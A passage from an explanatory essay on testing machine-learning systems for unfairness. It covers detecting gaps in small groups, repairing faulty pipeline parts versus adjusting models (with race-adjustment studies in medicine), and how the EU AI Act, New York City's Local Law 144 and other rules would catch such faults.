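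The average error rate won't reveal the problem either. If the other 10,000 customers have an error rate of 10%, adding the 200 raises the overall rate to just 10.06%.

The company could wait for more data, but it would need about 840 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 13%. If the group has 20 cases a week, that would take 42 weeks. The company could instead make the alert more sensitive, but this would cause more false alarms. Even at the usual 5% level, a company that checks 50 groups every week can expect two or three false alarms a week if nothing is wrong.

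Correcting for the number of checks makes small groups even harder to protect. Ali and colleagues compared 55 pairs of job advertisements, so they divided their 1% threshold by 55. With a similar correction for 50 groups, an observed error rate of 13% would trigger an alert only after about 1,080 cases, instead of about 385.

An alert also doesn't identify the faulty part. A bank can narrow the search by logging the software version in use and how many people in each group open the form, submit it, get a match in the linked database, receive a score and get approved. If women's completion rate falls on the day a new form appears, the form is the first place to look. The log can't prove that the form caused the drop, because something else may have changed that day.

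### When nobody records the group

Most of these methods require data on who belongs to which group. If a bank doesn't store race, it can't set an alert for Black applicants, and mlinspect has no column to follow. Facebook reported the sex of an advertisement's audience but not the race.

Ali and colleagues worked around this by using public voter records from North Carolina, which include race. They built audiences of white voters from some regions and Black voters from others. Facebook reported where people saw each advertisement, so the region indicated a viewer's likely race. For housing advertisements, they repeated the test with the regions reversed, in case people in different places wanted different homes. They could not assign a race to the showings outside the chosen regions, which were about 10% of the total.

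Companies sometimes guess the group from a name or address instead, but wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose the true error rates are 20% for B and 10% for A, and a fifth of the people labelled as each group really belong to the other. The measured rates would be

B: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%

A: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%

The ten-point gap now looks like six. This assumes the wrong guesses are unrelated to the model's errors. If the model does worst for people whose names lead the software to guess wrong, the distortion could be larger.

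Storing the real attribute would solve the measurement problem but put people's privacy at risk. The Dutch tax office kept nationalities it no longer needed, and its fraud investigators used them. A bank could reduce this risk by keeping the attribute in a separate database that only testers can open, or by asking a sample of volunteers. But if 5% of a group of 4,000 volunteer, the tester has only 200 cases, and the volunteers may not be typical. Releasing only rounded totals also protects privacy, but it distorts error rates most for small groups. Rounding to the nearest ten turns 26 errors out of 200 into 30, which raises the error rate from 13% to 15%, while 1,300 errors out of 10,000 stay the same.

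### When the data cannot identify the cause

Two different causes can leave the same records, in which case analysing those records can't show which one was responsible. For example, the invented lender's database would look the same if the eight women who gave up at the broken page had never tried to apply. The lender needs another source, such as a count of people who opened the page, and even that wouldn't show which of the women would have repaid.

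The cause is also hard to trace when two parts always change together. An employer that replaced the office camera and the face-recognition model on the same night couldn't tell how much each had narrowed the gap. If all of group A used one entrance and all of group B used another, each with its own camera, the employer also couldn't tell whether errors came from a camera's faults or a group's characteristics.

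A fault that affects every available measurement is impossible to detect from those measurements alone. A hospital that has only oximeter readings can't discover from them that the oximeter reads too high on dark skin, however many patients it treats.

In each of these cases, the tester needs a different kind of record, one that would differ depending on which of the two explanations is true. Examples are blood samples from some of the patients, or records from a few weeks in which the new camera runs with the old model. More records of the same kind don't help.

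## Should the faulty part be repaired, or should the model compensate?

Once a tester has traced a gap to a form, a sensor or a database, the product's owner can either repair that part or adjust the model to make the results more equal. Researchers have mostly worked on adjusting models. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) sorted earlier research by the stage of development it addresses and found that most of it concerns the statistical model, with a heavy emphasis on corrections.

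### Repairing the source

With the bank's broken loan form, only 24 of the 40 women who would repay get a loan, partly because eight of them give up at the faulty page. To match the men's rate of 75% without repairing the page, the bank would have to approve 30 of the remaining 32 women. The six extra loans would go to other women, so the eight who gave up would still have none. If 12 women gave up, only 28 would remain, and no adjustment could raise the number approved to 30.

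An adjustment can't restore lost information either. In the record-linkage example, the 60 qualified applicants in group B whose histories the software missed are among the 460 who appear to have none. If the lender compensates by approving 60 of those 460 at random, it will pick about eight qualified people and 52 unqualified ones. Repairing the linkage would identify the right 60, making the lender both fairer and more accurate. Black and colleagues argue more generally that a conflict between fairness and accuracy can arise because developers intervened in the wrong place.

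Repairs also last longer than adjustments to a model. If a bank uses one customer database for loans, fraud checks and marketing, a fault in it affects three models. Each model would need its own adjustment, which engineers would have to recheck after each retraining. The home-repair platform avoided this by replacing its rating scale instead of adjusting workers' scores.

### Compensating in the model

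The best argument for compensation is that some sources of unfairness can't be fixed soon, and people are harmed in the meantime. A hospital can't replace all its oximeters at once, for example. Others can't be fixed at all, because even a better questionnaire can't collect information that patients don't have, such as what illness a parent had.

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied a case like this in colorectal cancer prediction. Doctors use family history to predict the disease, but earlier studies found that this history is better known and documented for white patients. When a Black patient's record shows no family history, that may only mean that nobody asked or that the patient didn't know.

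The researchers used survey answers from 77,836 adults in the south-eastern United States, 69.1% of them Black. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a family history of the cancer (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know (7.2% against 4.4%), although a slightly higher share of them developed it within ten years.

The researchers then built two models of ten-year cancer risk. Both used age, sex, family history, screening history and lifestyle. The second also used race, and let the effect of family history differ by race. The table shows each model's estimate of a person's odds of cancer, relative to those of a white person with no reported family history and otherwise identical answers. For a rare disease, odds are almost the same as risk.

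| | No history reported | History reported |
|---|---|---|
| Without race, everyone | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| With race, white participants | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| With race, Black participants | 1.38 | 1.40 |

The last figure is the product of the model's factors for race, family history and the combination of both (1.38 × 1.80 × 0.564 ≈ 1.40). A reported family history therefore changes the second model's prediction substantially for white participants but hardly at all for Black participants.

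The model without race underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white participants. Including race brought predictions closer to actual risk for both groups and raised the share of Black participants in the half with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. But it barely improved the model's ability to distinguish Black participants who would get cancer from those who would not, raising the AUC from 0.608 to 0.611. The study measured the model's output, not who received screening.

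Zink and colleagues call under-reporting an important contributor to these results, but missed family histories alone don't seem enough to produce them. If 12% of Black participants had a family history, about twice the share who reported one, then about 6.5% of those who reported none would have one. If a family history raised their risk by 74%, as it did for white participants in a simpler analysis, the missed histories would raise the average risk of the group reporting none by about 5%. A reported history would still appear to raise risk by about 66%. The simpler analysis found no increase for Black participants, and the upper end of its margin of error was only a 29% increase.

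Only about 6% of Black participants reported a history, so most of the change in who counted as high-risk must come from the factor of 1.38 for the rest. The researchers attribute that factor to several causes, including unequal screening, access to care and environment. The adjustment therefore compensates for much more than one badly answered question. This helps if the aim is an accurate prediction today, but it doesn't show which of these causes to fix.

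### Objections to adjusting for race

Race adjustments have a bad history in medicine. Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, warned that these adjustments may direct more attention or resources to white patients. One formula for kidney function raised the result for Black patients by about 16%, on the conjecture that Black people have more muscle. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025), this made their kidneys look healthier than they were and delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants. If treatment required a value below 20, a Black patient with a true value of 18 would get a result of about 21 and not qualify.

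An adjustment can also go wrong when the recorded outcome is unequal. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (2026), adding race made a model miss more of the Black and Hispanic emergency patients who were admitted. Staff decide who is admitted, so admission doesn't directly measure illness. If staff admitted Black patients less often than others with the same symptoms, a model given race would learn that pattern, just as an essay grader given surnames could learn the penalty for names late in the alphabet. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that race adjustments may not help when the outcome is biased.

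Others question whether the benefit is worth the cost. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, note the concern that using race may encourage belief in biological differences between races or stigmatise patients. They then estimated what models for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer gain from it. Let r be a patient's risk, count the benefit of treating someone who has the disease as 1, and let c be the cost of treating anyone. The expected gain from treatment is

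r × (1 − c) − (1 − r) × c = r − c

so doctors should treat a patient when r is above c. For statins, a treatment to prevent heart disease, the threshold was 7.5%. If including race raises a patient's predicted risk from 7% to 8%, the patient now gets treatment, but the gain is only 0.08 − 0.075, or 0.005. At least 95% of people got the same recommendation with or without race, and the average gain was at most 2 per 10,000 people for any of the three diseases.

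The gain is larger when treatment is scarce. If a clinic can treat only people above 12%, a patient whose predicted risk rises to 13% gains 0.055, eleven times as much, although someone else may lose a place. With statins limited to the quarter of people at highest risk, Coots and colleagues estimated a gain of about 80 per 10,000 for Black patients. They assumed that the models that included race were accurate, so these figures don't measure how well an adjustment works with bad data.

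Sometimes developers can replace race with better information. The calculator UTICalc estimates the risk that a feverish child under two has a urinary infection. If the risk is 2% or more, it recommends collecting urine through a catheter, which is uncomfortable. The first version's inputs included whether the child was Black. The 2022 version replaced that input with earlier infections and how long the fever has lasted. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions. Among 112 Black children, the new version added 27 catheter recommendations and removed seven. Among 180 other children, it added eight and removed 35.

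The true positive rates of the two groups became more equal, but expected outcomes did not change significantly, either on average or in the gap between groups. The estimated gap did fall by more than half, and with so few children, the study could have missed a real improvement. The researchers calculated these outcomes from a diagram of possible decisions and valued them by their cost to patients or insurers, without observing anyone's health.

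Adjustments can also remain after the fault is gone. Suppose a hospital subtracts 1.5 points from the oximeter readings of patients with dark skin. When it buys oximeters without the error, the adjustment will make those readings 1.5 points too low. The hospital also has to know each patient's skin tone to make the adjustment, and many products don't store such attributes.

Repair is better when a fault loses people or records. Compensation makes more sense when everyone is still in the data, a value is wrong in a known way, and reliable outcomes are available to check the correction. Even then, the owner should write down which fault the adjustment corrects and retest the adjustment when the faulty part changes.

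### Does the cause matter?

Some people would say that the choice between repair and compensation should start from the harm, not from which part caused it. Fairlearn is a free toolkit for measuring and reducing unfairness in models. Its *Fairness in Machine Learning* defines unfairness by its impact on people, not by its cause or anyone's intent, on the practical grounds that the causes are hard to distinguish, can occur together and often make one another worse. By this definition, the women who gave up on the loan form suffered the same harm as if the model had refused them.

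Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, and not of technology. Drawing a boundary around the software leaves out people and institutions that help to produce the result, a mistake they call the framing trap. For example, a company might guarantee that its risk score keeps racial disparities below some limit if courts use certain cut-offs. The guarantee fails if judges follow the score only sometimes, or depart from it more often for some defendants. In Kentucky, judges' departures from the recommendation widened the racial gap in lenient bail.

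This is a fair criticism of any test that covers only the software, even one that includes the database and the screen. The amount of time a bank gives its loan officers affects who gets a loan, but it is not part of the software. An end-to-end test includes such influences, and a tester can vary some of them, for instance by giving a random half of the officers more time.

But an engineer can't tell what to change from the harm alone. The bank could measure the gap in approvals accurately and still spend a year retraining a model when the fault was on a web page.

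Knowing which part of the software caused the unfairness can also help a court. Selbst and colleagues describe the three steps of a US claim that an employment practice has a disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it to. The person suing must first show a large enough difference between groups, and the four-fifths rule is only part of that step. The employer can then argue that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that discriminates less. An employer might defend a difficult test as necessary, but it would struggle to defend missing subtitles or a failed database join that way, and the repaired part would itself be the less discriminatory alternative.

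Finding a less discriminatory model can be slow when the cause of the disparity is unknown. In 2020, the lending company Upstart agreed with the civil rights organisation NAACP and the law firm Relman Colfax to have its lending model investigated. As Black and colleagues recount, the investigators found a legally relevant difference in selection rates between Black and white applicants. Because of the legal risk, they ruled out methods that used race to change the model and instead tested models with different combinations of inputs. They found a less discriminatory model with somewhat lower accuracy, but Upstart had updated its own model before they finished.

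Black and colleagues suggest that tools for locating the source of the gap might have led to a better alternative sooner. Nobody has shown this for Upstart, and the gap could have come from the inputs. They make a stronger legal point, that investigators who repair a form or a database can use race to measure the result without using it to decide who gets a loan.

### Who looks for the cause?

Developers have wanted help finding the faulty part for years. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) interviewed 35 people who worked on machine-learning products at ten large companies and surveyed 267 others. Teams often struggled to isolate the causes of unfairness and lost time on dead ends. One interviewee wanted a way to "identify the component where we mess up".

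Of the survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a problem, 73% had tried collecting more training data, the most common method. More data often fails to fix the problem when the fault is in the measurement, as the oximeter and the biased hiring ratings show. Several teams preferred small "band-aid" fixes because they feared side effects from larger changes, but some of these fixes, such as blocking certain outputs, harmed other users.

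Some teams changed the product around the model. One team's image-captioning software kept labelling female doctors as nurses, so they replaced both labels with "healthcare professional". Users no longer saw the mistake, although the model could presumably still make it. The researchers deliberately approached teams whose products had attracted bad press, so their interviewees may have cared more about fairness than most developers.

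The newer interviews by de Souza Santos and colleagues suggest that the work still falls mainly to people who handle data and models. Data scientists and programmers did most of the fairness testing, while professional testers had a limited role, such as suggesting scenarios. One participant said the team had not thoroughly tested how its model would react to large changes in lighting. This kind of problem caused dark faces to be under-exposed in border photographs.

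Training in machine learning doesn't seem to be enough to trace a harm to its cause. Black and colleagues gave 37 graduate students, who had all taken at least one machine-learning class, a 45-minute lecture on how choices at each stage of development can cause harm. The students then had 30 minutes to explain a harm in an area they had chosen. Many gave vague causes such as "biased data". A group studying child-welfare software blamed harm to Black families on a race field that offered only "White", "Black" and "Other". That field loses information mostly about people recorded as "Other", so it's a weak explanation for harm to Black families. The exercise was short and had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how experienced engineers would do with access to a real system.

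### What the rules would catch

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of the current rules. As adopted in 2024, its Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for bias. The article also covers how they collected and cleaned the data and what data is missing. A provider that deleted a quarter of one group's records would have to consider the effect of the deletion. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative.

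Article 14 requires an interface that lets people oversee the system, understand its output and guard against relying on it too much. Article 16 requires compliance with EU accessibility law, which could cover a video interview without subtitles. These articles don't specifically address rating scales or alphabetical queues, though examining the training data might reveal their effects.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act and postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. Only one, on quality management,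 had appeared by October 2026.

The amendment also makes testing easier by adding Article 4a, which lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, with safeguards, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias under Article 10 (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*).

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, is narrower. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor check them every year. For each sex, racial or ethnic group and combination of the two, the auditor calculates

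impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio between groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women start an application, a faulty page drives away 20 of the women, and the tool selects half of the men and half of the women who apply. The auditor compares 50 of 100 men with 40 of 80 women and reports a ratio of 1, but counting everyone who started would give 0.8. A database fault that lowered women's scores would affect the ratio, but the auditor would not have to find the cause. The required categories also leave out age and disability, so the audit would not show whether deaf applicants did badly.

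A US health rule, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (CustomsMobile copy, checked in February 2026), bans discrimination through such tools but focuses mainly on their inputs. It requires hospitals and other health organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. This requirement would draw attention to the cancer model that uses race, but not necessarily to the one that omits race, which underestimated the risk for Black participants.

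Two voluntary documents are broader in scope. Under IEEE 7003, a standard from an international engineering association, developers should record possible sources of bias in a "bias profile", identify who a system affects and monitor the system after release. NIST SP 1270, published in 2022 by the US standards institute that tested face recognition, divides bias into systemic, human and statistical kinds, and its glossary includes measurement, ranking and presentation bias. Either could lead a team to examine a database or a screen, but neither sets a threshold that a system must meet.

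| Rule | Fault in a database | Fault in a screen |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes, if it affects training or test data; partly for live data | Partly, through accessibility and human oversight |
| New York City audit | May show the gap, but not the cause | Not if people give up before applying or a recruiter misuses a score |
| US health rule | Only under the general ban, unless the tool uses a listed attribute | The same |
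| IEEE 7003 and NIST SP 1270 | If the team chooses to look | If the team chooses to look |

A simple filter could fall outside both the EU and New York laws. The AI Act is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, and Local Law 144 applies to tools based on machine learning, statistics or similar methods. An age limit like the one iTutorGroup allegedly used needs none of these methods. The EEOC could still sue over it, because age-discrimination law applies whatever software an employer uses.
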